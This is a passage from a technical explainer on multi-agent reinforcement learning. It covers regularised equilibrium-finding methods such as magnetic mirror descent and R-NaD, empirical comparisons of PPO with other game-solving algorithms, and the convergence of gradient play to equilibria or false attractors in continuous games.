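Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125 and the distance by about 0.955, so the distance halves roughly every 15 steps.

This penalty pulls the players towards x = y = 0, which happens to be the equilibrium. If it pulled them towards x = y = 1 with the same strength, they would settle at x = −0.2 and y = 0.6, which has exploitability 0.4. In general, the penalty makes learning converge, but to the equilibrium of a different game.

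### Regret minimisation

Another option is to let the policies cycle and use their average. As the first section showed, the exploitability of two learners' average policies is half the sum of their average regrets, so if both have low regret, their average play is close to equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), published by Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007, applies this to sequential games by running a separate regret minimiser in every information state. It weights each one's feedback so that low regret in every state implies low regret in the whole game. CFR generally converges faster than fictitious play or double oracle and is the standard method for games small enough to store in a table.

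Counterfactual regret minimisation is harder to use with neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the most direct version learns from sampled games and corrects for how likely each sample was, and that this correction makes the feedback very noisy in long games. ESCHER, a later method, avoids the correction but has to collect its data with a player that moves uniformly at random and may rarely reach the situations that matter. These methods also need a way to produce the average policy, such as the second network in neural fictitious self-play. A method whose latest policy converges would not need this.

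### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, propose such a method, magnetic mirror descent. In each situation, the new policy π is the one that maximises

(expected value of q under π) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

Here q(a) is the estimated payoff of action a against the current opponent, π_t is the current policy, and ρ is a fixed reference policy, called the "magnet". KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are equal and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards high payoffs, the second pulls the policy towards the magnet with weight α, and the third limits how far the policy moves in one step. If the magnet is uniform, the second term is equivalent to an entropy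 bonus, which rewards more random play.

The maximum has a formula:

new π(a) is proportional to [π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

With two actions and a uniform magnet, each update adds η times the difference in payoff to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities), then divides the result by 1 + αη. The division shrinks the log-odds towards zero, where both actions are equally likely. If α = 0, the division has no effect and the payoff differences accumulate, which is one of the rules that cycle.

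Sokota and colleagues prove that in a one-shot zero-sum game the policies converge if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Each step divides the remaining distance, measured by a KL divergence, by at least 1 + αη. They prove a similar result for sequential games when each policy is written as a list of sequence probabilities, as in the programs for measuring exploitability. They had no proof for the version most like ordinary reinforcement learning, which applies the update separately in each information state, but it converged in their experiments.

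### The regularised limit

At the limit of the update, π(a) is proportional to ρ(a)e^(q(a)/α). If the magnet ρ is uniform, this policy is a quantal response equilibrium, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium. Better actions are more likely, but every action has nonzero probability.

Consider the zero-sum game with payoffs [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] to player 1, who picks the row. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose their first move with probability 2/5 and player 1 earns 0.2 on average. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of their first moves (q is now a probability, not a payoff). For player 1, the first move earns 5q − 2 more than the second. For player 2, it earns 2 − 5p more. The regularised equilibrium therefore solves

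log(p/(1 − p)) = (5q − 2)/α, log(q/(1 − q)) = (2 − 5p)/α.

| Weight α | p | q | Exploitability | Steps that guarantee halving the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.016 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.0016 | 28,000 |

At p = q = 2/5 both moves earn the same, so an entropy bonus of any size gives each player a reason to move towards 1/2. Player 1 does so, but player 2 ends up slightly further from 1/2, because its first move loses more often when player 1 plays its own first move more often. In rock-paper-scissors the entropy bonus would not shift the equilibrium, which is already uniform. This symmetric game, which most introductions use, is therefore a poor test of whether a regularised method finds the equilibrium.

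Exploitability in the table falls roughly in proportion to α. The last column assumes the largest step size the theorem allows, and actual convergence may be faster. Because the allowed step size also shrinks with α, cutting α by a factor of 10 can make convergence 100 times slower.

### Lowering the weight

The usual solution is to start with a large weight and lower it during training. The large weight quickly brings the policies near the equilibrium, so training has less distance to cover at each smaller weight. Sokota and colleagues tested this on four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, lowering both the weight and the step size over time. The latest policies approached the Nash equilibrium about as fast as CFR's average policies, or faster. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, still performed best overall. The theorem covers only a constant weight, so the evidence that the declining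 schedule reaches equilibrium is experimental.

They also ran the method with neural networks on Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, estimating exploitability by training an opponent for 10 million steps. Magnetic mirror descent did much better than neural fictitious self-play and PPO, whose estimated exploitability did not reliably fall. But they tuned their own method's weight and step size and left the other two at their default settings.

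### Regularised Nash dynamics

The weight can also stay constant if the reference policy moves. Perolat and colleagues developed this in 2020, and a larger team used it in Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards. When a player takes action a, subtract α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from its reward and add the same amount to the opponent's. This penalises actions that the player chooses more often than the reference policy does, and the game stays zero-sum.
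2. Learn in the changed game. Each action's probability grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average, until the policies stop moving.
3. Make the resulting policies the new reference policies and start again.

During step 2, the KL divergence from the changed game's equilibrium to the current policies falls at a rate of at least α times its size. This makes the divergence a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls towards zero, so the policies converge to that equilibrium. Across rounds, the divergence from the true Nash equilibrium to the reference policies also falls, by at least as much as the reference policies move. The reference policies stop moving only when they reach the true equilibrium.

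Perolat and colleagues (2022) illustrate the first round in matching pennies with α = 0.2 and both reference policies set to 99.9% heads. The later rounds below come from solving the same equations from each new starting point.

| Round | Matcher's probability of heads | Other player's probability of heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
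| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.024 |

The weight never changes, so each round converges equally fast, but the bias disappears because the policies move towards a better target each time.

DeepNash applies R-NaD to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10^535 possible states. It does not use exploitability as a loss because this would require estimating a best response during training, which the paper calls "computationally intractable in Stratego". R-NaD instead has a progress measure that does not need to be computed, the divergence from the changed game's equilibrium. It converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game only over many rounds.

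The proofs assume exact payoffs and continuous time. DeepNash uses sampled games and a neural network, runs each round for a fixed number of steps, and blends each set of changed rewards into the next. It also removes very unlikely actions from the policy, because the network gives every action some probability and the resulting rare mistakes hurt its play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players, which placed it third on the Gravon games site. Against existing Stratego programs, it won more than 97% of its games overall. These results show that it plays well, but the KataGo attacks are a reason not to treat them as evidence of low exploitability.

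### The 7,000-run comparison

Magnetic mirror descent increases payoffs, keeps the policy random and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues observed that standard policy gradient methods do the same. PPO, for example, has an entropy bonus and stops rewarding changes in an action's probability beyond a set ratio. Its poor reputation in games with hidden information could therefore come from bad settings. Researchers usually treat it as a baseline that is expected to lose, and the entropy bonus that works in these games is larger than is usual with a single agent.

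To test this, they compared seven algorithms:

- PPO, magnetic mirror descent and PPG (phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO), which they call generic policy gradient methods
- R-NaD
- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO, for double oracle
- ESCHER, for regret minimisation

They used the five games for which they had written programs that compute exact exploitability. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five settings with the lowest average final exploitability on ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole experiment took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

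The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, although in Dark Hex several of its settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others.

Direct matches gave similar results. The table shows magnetic mirror descent's average winnings per game, where a win is worth 1 and each algorithm moves first in half of the games.

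| Game | Against PPO | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar. They tested only one method from each family, and for fictitious play and double oracle they used the original version, although dozens of variants exist. In preliminary experiments all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so a slower method might catch up. The search might also have missed good settings for the losing methods that lie far from the defaults.

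The search may also have favoured the winners, the generic methods. It started from each algorithm's default settings, except that Rudolph and colleagues replaced the generic methods' default entropy bonus with the value Sokota and colleagues had tuned for two of the same five games. This is reasonable if the goal is to find out whether PPO can work, but the other algorithms had no equivalent advantage.

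The comparison used exploitability to select settings, not as the loss. It therefore shows that PPO can reach low exploitability and that exact measurements can identify the settings that do so. A developer working on Stratego could not select settings this way and would have to rely on match results or learned exploiters.

### A less noisy gradient

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) addresses a source of noise in PPO. PPO updates each action according to its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The usual estimate, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up how much the predicted value changes with each move in the rest of the game.

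Consider matching pennies played in turn, with the first player's coin hidden from the second player. At equilibrium, the second player picks at random, so the first player's choice has an advantage of 0. But every game ends in a win or a loss, so the advantage estimate is always 1 or −1, even if the value predictions are perfect. With a single agent, this noise fades as the policy becomes less random, but it persists at a mixed equilibrium because the players keep randomising.

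Fan and Farina train a network to predict the value of every action, using the hidden information only during training. They replace the value of the action a player took later in the game with the average value over that player's policy. They prove that if the network is accurate enough, this gives a smaller error than GAE with perfect value predictions.

Fan and Farina's method, variance-reduced policy optimisation, had over 15% lower exact exploitability than magnetic mirror descent, PPG and two versions of PPO on Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. It used about 5% more computation. The baselines did better than in Rudolph and colleagues' paper, but they used library defaults for their method-specific settings, so more tuning might narrow the gap. The method also beat the strongest previous program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game. At no-limit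 hold'em it won 0.033 big blinds per hand against Slumbot, a strong poker program, with a margin of error of 0.019. Fan and Farina say this is not a decisive win.

The method's loss still includes a term that pulls the policy towards uniform. Cited proofs show that regularised policy gradients can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, but no general proof covers PPO or this method with neural networks.

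### A better reference policy

A uniform reference policy works poorly when most actions are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier et al., 2026) shows this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player must walk to a particular square of a grid to make a move, or forfeit. While the entropy bonus is strong, it pushes the policy towards random walks that end in a forfeit. Once the bonus is weak enough for the players to reach the squares, it is too weak to keep them mixing between rock, paper and scissors, and they settle near a single move.

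Their solution is a moving magnet, similar to the one in R-NaD but updated continuously. It is a copy of the policy network whose weights are a running average of the network's past weights:

magnet weights = (1 − τ) × old magnet weights + τ × current weights.

The magnet stops forfeiting as the policy does, so the pull towards it can stay strong throughout training. With this change, PPO learned the grid version of rock-paper-scissors within 2 million steps. With a uniform magnet and a steadily falling weight, PPO made no progress for about 7 million steps. The new method had lower exploitability in most of the nine games tested, and the magnet itself was often less exploitable than the latest policy. The new method was no better than the baselines in ordinary rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, where there are no useless actions to avoid. The underlying games were all tiny, and Maidment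 and colleagues again chose each method's settings with a search.

### Starting games in the middle

The grid games come from Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. In the hardest versions, a player has no spare time. A player choosing at random among five actions at each step completes any particular 10-step route about once in 9.8 million attempts. Lanier and colleagues therefore start some training games in the middle, from positions in recorded games. The recordings need to cover many different situations but need not show good strategy.

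In a grid version of Goofspiel with 20-step routes, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful and stayed at an exploitability of about 6. Training that started from recorded positions kept improving.

But changing where games start can also change the equilibrium. Suppose the players take turns in the 2-by-2 game above, with player 1's move hidden, and every training game starts just after player 1 has moved. If player 1 chose both moves equally often in the recordings, player 2 loses 0.5 on average with its first move and breaks even with its second, so it learns to always play the second. That is the best response to the recordings, but in the real game player 1 can adapt by always playing its own second move, winning 1 each time instead of the game's value of 0.2.

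Lanier and colleagues built a similar game to test this. When all training games started from recorded positions, exploitability stayed above 0.7. When half of them started at the beginning and the policy could see which kind of game it was in, exploitability came close to zero, because the policy could learn separate behaviour for the real game. They found little sign of bias in Kuhn poker or Goofspiel, and in the hardest Goofspiel games, always starting from recorded positions worked better than mixing the two kinds of start. They could compare these options because the grid games reduce to small games whose exploitability can be computed exactly. Developers couldn't do this for a game like StarCraft, which the method is meant for.

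## What gradient learning converges to in games

Regularised methods change the loss so that gradient learning converges. Without this change, each player follows the gradient of its own payoff, which can fail in worse ways than cycling. The players can converge to a profile that is not an equilibrium, or drift away from an equilibrium they started close to.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) show in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that, in general, gradient learning can be attracted to points that are not equilibria, and that some equilibria do not attract it.

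### Gradient play and local equilibria

Player i chooses a list of numbers x_i, such as the weights of its neural network. It wants a low cost f_i, which depends on everybody's choices. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, so a player gains when its cost falls. In gradient play, all players update at the same time:

new x_i = x_i − γ_i × (gradient of f_i with respect to x_i),

where γ_i is player i's learning rate and the gradient treats the other players' choices as fixed. Policy gradient methods with several learners have this form. So does the usual training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data.

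Gradient play stops at a critical point, where every player's own gradient is zero. If the choices have no upper or lower limits, every Nash equilibrium is a critical point, because a player with a nonzero gradient could gain by taking a small step. But a critical point need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a player's gradient is also zero at a strict local maximum of its loss, where every small step would lower that loss.

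A gradient describes only how a player's cost changes near its current policy, so most of this research looks for local Nash equilibria, where no player can gain by making a small change to its own policy. A critical point is a local Nash equilibrium if each player's cost curves upwards in every direction in which that player can change its own policy. In almost all smooth games, every local equilibrium passes this test.

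A local equilibrium can be highly exploitable even though both players' gradients are zero there. If a player's cost has two valleys, the bottom of the shallower one is locally optimal no matter how much the player could gain by moving to the deeper one.

### How eigenvalues decide what attracts

Suppose that there are two players and each chooses a single number. The matrix of second derivatives is

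J = [[a, b], [c, d]].

The entries a and d are the players' own curvatures. They measure how much a player's gradient changes when that player moves. The entries b and c measure how much a player's gradient changes when the other player moves. Near a critical point, with both learning rates equal to γ, the displacement e from that point follows

new e = e − γJe.

J multiplies a displacement along one of its eigenvectors by a number λ, the eigenvalue. Each step multiplies that displacement by 1 − γλ. With small steps, the displacement shrinks if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, in which case the players spiral inwards if the real part is positive and outwards if it is negative.

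A critical point is therefore an attractor if all the eigenvalues of J have positive real parts. It is a saddle if some are positive and others negative, so that play approaches it from some directions and leaves in others. For a two-by-two matrix, the condition for an attractor is

a + d > 0 and ad − bc > 0.

The condition for a local equilibrium is a > 0 and d > 0. This depends only on the players' own curvatures, while attraction also depends on how they react to each other, so a point can meet either condition without the other. In ordinary single-learner training, J is the second-derivative matrix of one loss, so it is always symmetric and its attractors are minima of that loss. In a game, b and c usually differ, which makes J asymmetric.

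### Three small games

In each of these games, the only critical point is the origin, where both players choose 0.

| Game | Costs | J | Eigenvalues | Equilibrium at the origin? | Attractor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | f1 = x1² + 3x1x2, f2 = −x2²/2 − x1x2 | [[2, 3], [−1, −1]] | 0.5 ± 0.87i | no | yes |
| B | f1 = x1²/2 + 4x1x2, f2 = x2²/2 + x1x2 | [[1, 4], [1, 1]] | 3 and −1 | yes | no |
| C (zero-sum) | f1 = x1² + 2x1x2 + x2²/2, f2 = −f1 | [[2, 2], [−2, −1]] | 0.5 ± 1.32i | no | yes |

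Gradient play converges to the origin in game A, even though exploitability there is infinite. If player 1 stays at the origin, player 2's cost is −x2²/2, which decreases without bound as player 2 moves away in either direction.

Suppose play starts at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 with learning rates of 0.1. Player 2 moves away from zero, as it should. Player 1's cost contains the term 3x1x2, so player 1 moves in the opposite direction, and faster. After six steps, x1 is about −1.35 and x2 about 1.32. Player 2's gradient depends on x1 + x2, which is now negative, so player 2 turns back. Whenever player 2 moves away from zero, player 1's response reverses player 2's gradient. That gradient is correct at each step if x1 stays fixed, but x1 keeps changing.

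In game B, the origin is the only Nash equilibrium, because player 1's unique best response is −4x2, player 2's is −x1, and both conditions hold only at zero. With learning rates of 0.1, each step shrinks a displacement along the line x1 = 2x2 by 30% and increases one along x1 = −2x2 by 10%, so the players converge to the equilibrium only if they start exactly on the line x1 = 2x2. If they start at (0.002, −0.001), they are past (2, −1) after 73 steps.

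This failure is not obviously bad for the players. At (2, −1), player 1's cost is −6 and player 2's is −1.5, compared with 0 for both at the equilibrium. Both players gain if they move in opposite directions, but neither can gain by moving away from the equilibrium alone. If each choice had to lie between −1 and 1, the profiles (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would also be equilibria, and gradient play would end at one of them.

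Game C is zero-sum, so exploitability and the value of the game have their full meaning. Player 1 wants f = x1² + 2x1x2 + x2²/2 to be small and player 2 wants it to be large. Choices again lie between −1 and 1. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, so f averages 1/2. Gradient play instead attracts both players to 0, where f = 0 and player 2 is making its worst possible response to player 1's equilibrium choice. Player 2 could gain 1/2 by switching to 1 or −1, so exploitability is 1/4.

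### General-sum, zero-sum and potential games

Mazumdar and colleagues work out which of these failures can happen in each of three classes of games. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. The simplest example is a game in which all players share the same cost.

| Class of game | Is every attractor a local equilibrium? | Does every strict local equilibrium attract? |
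|---|---|---|
| General-sum | no (game A) | no (game B) |
| Two-player zero-sum | no (game C) | yes |
| Potential | yes | no |

"Strict" here means that each player's own curvature is positive in every direction.

In a two-player zero-sum game, c = −b. If a critical point is a strict local equilibrium, a and d are positive, and in continuous time the squared distance to it changes at the rate

−2(a e1² + d e2²),

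which is negative. The terms with b and c have cancelled, much as the payoffs did in the proof for fictitious play. Close to such an equilibrium, the distance to it is therefore a progress measure, and the equilibrium is the limit. In matching pennies both curvatures are zero, so the distance stays constant, and the penalty in the previous section works by adding curvature.

In a potential game, J is the second-derivative matrix of the potential, so it is symmetric. A symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues has only positive diagonal entries, so every attractor passes the test for a local equilibrium. However, some equilibria are not attractors. For example, if two players share the cost x1²/2 + 2x1x2 + x2²/2, the origin is an equilibrium because neither can gain by moving alone. But if they move in opposite directions by the same amount t, the cost falls to −t². The origin is therefore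 not a minimum of the potential, and gradient play leaves it. Any local minimum that gradient play reaches in a potential game is also a local equilibrium. In a cooperative game like the example, avoiding some equilibria may well be an advantage.

In a general-sum game, a strict local equilibrium can be an attractor or a saddle, but it can't repel play in every direction. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the players' loss gradients add up to the sum of the players' own curvatures, which is positive. At least one eigenvalue therefore has a positive real part, which means gradient descent is attracted to the equilibrium along at least one direction.

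None of these results involves exploitability, and gradient play does not compute it, because each player trains only on its own cost. A developer who sees the gradients shrink to zero can't tell from this alone whether the players have reached an equilibrium. Checking the curvature of each player's cost in that player's own parameters would distinguish game A from a real local equilibrium. Training a new best response would do the same and also detect lower-cost strategies further away.

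### Why gradient play misses saddles

In game B, the starts that lead to the equilibrium form a line, and a randomly chosen point in the plane has probability zero of lying on it. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the same is true in general. If the players' gradients never change faster than L times the distance moved, and every learning rate is below 1/L, then the starting points from which gradient play converges to a saddle have zero total volume. The proof has three steps:

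1. The update never sends two different profiles to the same place. If it did, the difference between their updates would have to equal the distance between them. With a learning rate below 1/L, the difference between the updates is always smaller than that distance. The update can therefore be run backwards, and its reverse is also smooth.
2. Near a saddle, the stable manifold theorem applies. This is a standard result about systems that change over time. It implies that the profiles whose future path stays close to the saddle all lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like the line in game B. Such a surface has zero volume.
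3. A path that converges to the saddle must eventually enter this surface and stay on it. Its starting point is therefore one of the points obtained by running the update backwards from the surface some number of times. Running a smooth update backwards turns a set of zero volume into another set of zero volume, and combining a countable number of such sets still gives zero volume.

The result holds however close to the saddle the players start, and even if their learning rates differ. A similar result holds when the players only have noisy estimates of their gradients, as in reinforcement learning. This second result requires learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, policies that stay bounded, and noise in every direction, so that the noise can't hold the players on the surface.

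The theorem does not establish where the players go instead. If each player controls one number, we can choose each player's cost function so that its gradient with respect to that number is any smooth function, and gradient play can then reproduce any smooth motion. Mazumdar and colleagues give a two-player game whose gradient play is the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a permanent cycle, and a three-player game whose gradient play is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Neither behaviour can occur in a potential game, because gradient play keeps lowering the potential.

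### In what sense the avoided equilibria are stable

Mathematicians use "stable" in two senses here, and the equilibrium in game B is stable in only one of them. It is structurally stable, meaning it survives small changes to the costs. For example, changing player 1's cost from x1²/2 + 4x1x2 to x1²/2 + 4.1x1x2 + 0.1x1 moves the equilibrium from (0, 0) to about (0.032, −0.032), but it is still the only one. Such equilibria are therefore not accidents of particular payoffs.

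The same equilibrium is unstable under gradient play because J has a negative eigenvalue. This instability is also robust, since small changes in the costs change the eigenvalues only slightly (from 3 and −1 to about 3.02 and −1.02 in the example). Small payoff errors, such as those from an imperfect simulator, will neither remove the equilibrium nor make it an attractor.

### Learning rates can decide the limit

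Learning rates affect which points attract gradient learning, even though they are not part of the definition of an equilibrium. If player 2 learns τ times as fast as player 1, the second row of J is multiplied by τ, so the matrix for game C becomes [[2, 2], [−2τ, −τ]]. Now ad − bc is 2τ, which is always positive, and a + d is 2 − τ, which is negative when τ > 2. The origin therefore stops attracting when player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1, because player 2 can then move away from it before player 1 reacts. This threshold applies to very small steps, and it falls to about 1.67 if player 1's learning rate is 0.1.

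Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, prove that this is typical of two-player games in which each player chooses one number. A strict local equilibrium that attracts for one value of τ attracts for all of them, while a point that is not an equilibrium may attract for some values of τ but not for all. A point attracts when a + τd and ad − bc are both positive, and the sign of ad − bc does not depend on τ. At a strict local equilibrium, a and d are both positive, so a + τd is positive for every τ. If one of them is negative, a large or small enough τ makes the sum negative.

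In principle, a developer could use this to test the point where training ended, by changing the ratio of the learning rates and checking whether play stays there. But speeding up only one player isn't enough. If we swap the roles in game C so that player 1 would gain by leaving the origin, the origin attracts whenever player 2 learns more than half as fast as player 1, so speeding up player 2 can make this bad point attract.

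Chasnov and colleagues add that equilibria lose this robustness when players choose several numbers. Suppose player 1 chooses x and u, player 2 chooses y, and their costs are

f1 = x²/2 + 5u² + xy + 13uy, f2 = y²/2 − xy + uy.

The origin is the only equilibrium. It attracts the players when their learning rates are equal, but not once player 2 learns more than about 7.2 times as fast as player 1. The interaction between u and y drives the players away from the origin. The interaction between x and y holds them back, but x responds too late when y moves quickly. In a two-player zero-sum game, unequal learning rates can't stop a strict local equilibrium from attracting nearby players, because the sum of the players' squared distances from it, each divided by that player's learning rate, always falls.

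Most reinforcement learning code sets each network's learning rate separately, and people usually choose these rates for speed and smooth training curves. In a general-sum game, the rates may also determine which strategy profile training ends at.

### Linear-quadratic games

To find out how common avoided equilibria are, Mazumdar and colleagues turned to linear-quadratic games, a standard test case in control theory. Two players jointly steer one system, a little like two people pushing the same cart. The state of the system is a pair of numbers z, and it changes according to

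next z = Az + B1u1 + B2u2,

where u1 and u2 are the players' pushes and A, B1 and B2 are fixed matrices. Each player's push is a linear function of the state, u_i = −K_i z, and the player learns the two numbers in K_i. Its cost adds up, over all time steps, a quadratic penalty for being away from zero and another for its own effort. With a single player, policy gradient provably finds the best K. With two players, there are other ways to compute a global Nash equilibrium, so one can check whether policy gradient would find it.

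They varied two constants in player 2's cost: q, the penalty on one part of the state, and r, the penalty on effort. For each setting they drew 1,000 random matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium of each game, and calculated the eigenvalues of J there. In every setting, the global equilibrium was a saddle in at least 5% of the games, and in the worst settings it was a saddle in about 25%. Policy gradient would almost surely miss the equilibrium in the games where it was a saddle.

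These percentages depend on how the games were drawn. In the 2019 follow-up, *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues also varied b, the effect of player 2's push on the first part of the state. They found no avoided equilibria for b between −0.5 and 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, because b = 0 seems to belong to both experiments, and at least 5% of the games in the first one had avoided equilibria. The results are good evidence that avoided equilibria are easy to find, but they don't support a general estimate of how often they occur.

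The follow-up also proves that in linear-quadratic games every critical point is a Nash equilibrium if the starting states vary in every direction. When the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces the single-player problem, in which a zero gradient means that the policy is optimal. So these games have no points like the origin in game A. But if the only equilibrium is a saddle, the players can't converge to any fixed pair of policies from a random start.

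Mazumdar and colleagues simulated two such games, starting the players within 0.25 of the equilibrium and using a learning rate of 0.05. In both games, the players moved away and settled into a permanent cycle. The average of their policies over time did not approach the equilibrium either.

The earlier result about averages does not apply here because the games are not zero-sum and because averaging the numbers in K is not the same as mixing the past policies. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) describes constructed zero-sum games in which averages fail too. In "Forsaken Matching Pennies", for example, the latest profile of many learning algorithms does not converge, and the average of their profiles is not even a critical point. The usual argument about averages requires each player's payoff to be concave in that player's own choice, and the payoffs in these games are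 not.

Later work has found conditions under which policy gradient converges in linear-quadratic games, and *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024) describes several. In games with a fixed number of steps, versions of policy gradient provably converge if the system is noisy enough in a particular sense, or under a more general condition called diagonal dominance. Roughly, diagonal dominance limits how strongly the players affect each other compared with how strongly they affect themselves. In Game B, by contrast, player 2's move affects player 1's gradient four times as much as player 1's own move does. The paper itself adds a relative entropy penalty to the costs, so its target is the equilibrium of the penalised game, as with the entropy bonus in the previous section.

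*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) tests policy iteration, an alternative to policy gradient that needs no learning rate, on 1,000 random two-player games and 1,000 random four-player games. It converged much faster and more reliably than two refined versions of policy gradient. The suggested explanation is that policy gradient overshoots because it uses only the other players' current policies, while policy iteration also accounts for how those policies are changing. The gradient methods used one fixed learning rate for all games, so tuning it for each game might have narrowed the gap.

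### An algorithm that stops only at local equilibria

For two-player zero-sum games, one can remove the false attractors by changing the update. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, propose an algorithm called local symplectic surgery. Split J into the players' own curvatures, S, and their interactions, A:

J = S + A, where S = [[a, 0], [0, d]] and A = [[0, b], [−b, 0]].

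A point like the origin in game C attracts only because A outweighs the negative curvature in S. Let ω be the vector of both players' gradients, and let Jᵀ be J with its rows and columns swapped, which equals S − A. In simplified form, the players follow

dz/ds = −(ω + JᵀJ⁻¹ω) / 2,

where z is the profile. Near a critical point, ω is approximately J times the displacement e, so the second term is approximately Jᵀe. The average of J and Jᵀ is S, and the interactions cancel. What remains is

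de/ds = −Se.

A critical point is now attracting exactly when each player's curvature in its own parameters is positive, which makes the point a strict local equilibrium. The eigenvalues of S are real, so the players no longer spiral around it. Earlier corrections such as consensus optimisation and the symplectic gradient adjustment were meant to reduce this spiralling, but Mazumdar and colleagues show that both can still converge to points that are not equilibria.

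In game C, S = [[2, 0], [0, −1]]. Player 1 approaches 0, while player 2 correctly moves away from it, since it gains by leaving. If the choices have no limits, though, game C has no equilibrium and player 2 keeps moving away forever. Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can diverge when no equilibrium exists or when it starts too far from one. It can also enter a cycle elsewhere. If the players do settle at a point, it is guaranteed to be a local equilibrium, apart from degenerate cases.

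Calculating J⁻¹ is impractical for a neural network because J has one row for every weight in the two players' networks. The algorithm instead trains an additional vector v, the same length as z, by gradient descent to approximate J⁻¹ω. The updates need only products of J or Jᵀ with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Each step still takes more computation than plain gradient play. The vector v must also be trained faster than the policies, and until it catches up, the players behave almost as they would under plain gradient play and may circle a false attractor for a while.

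Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a function of two variables where gradient play has four attractors, three of which are local equilibria. Gradient play reached all four, depending on where it started, while the new method reached only the three equilibria. They also trained a small GAN to reproduce data with eight clusters. The new method learned the right distribution, but gradient play soon produced only some of the clusters. Both methods started from the same weights, but one comparison on a small network is weak evidence about large ones.

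In *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024) present another method for which only strict local equilibria are attracting. Unlike the earlier work, they also prove how fast the method converges once it is close. A faster version first moves to the nearest critical point of any kind, then checks the curvatures there and leaves if the point is not an equilibrium. On the same two-variable function, this version needed fewer steps than local symplectic surgery from 10,000 random starts, although it sometimes lost time by first visiting a critical point that was not an equilibrium. In a small GAN with four clusters, plain gradient play found two, while the new method and local symplectic surgery found all four, although the results of local symplectic surgery got worse with further training.

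Comparing the methods by number of steps makes the newer one look more efficient than it is, because each of its steps requires solving equations that involve the full matrix of second derivatives. Gupta and colleagues say this can take a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions. They also prove convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. These methods can converge only to a local equilibrium, but they do not make it likely that a large training run will reach one.

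### Conditions on the game

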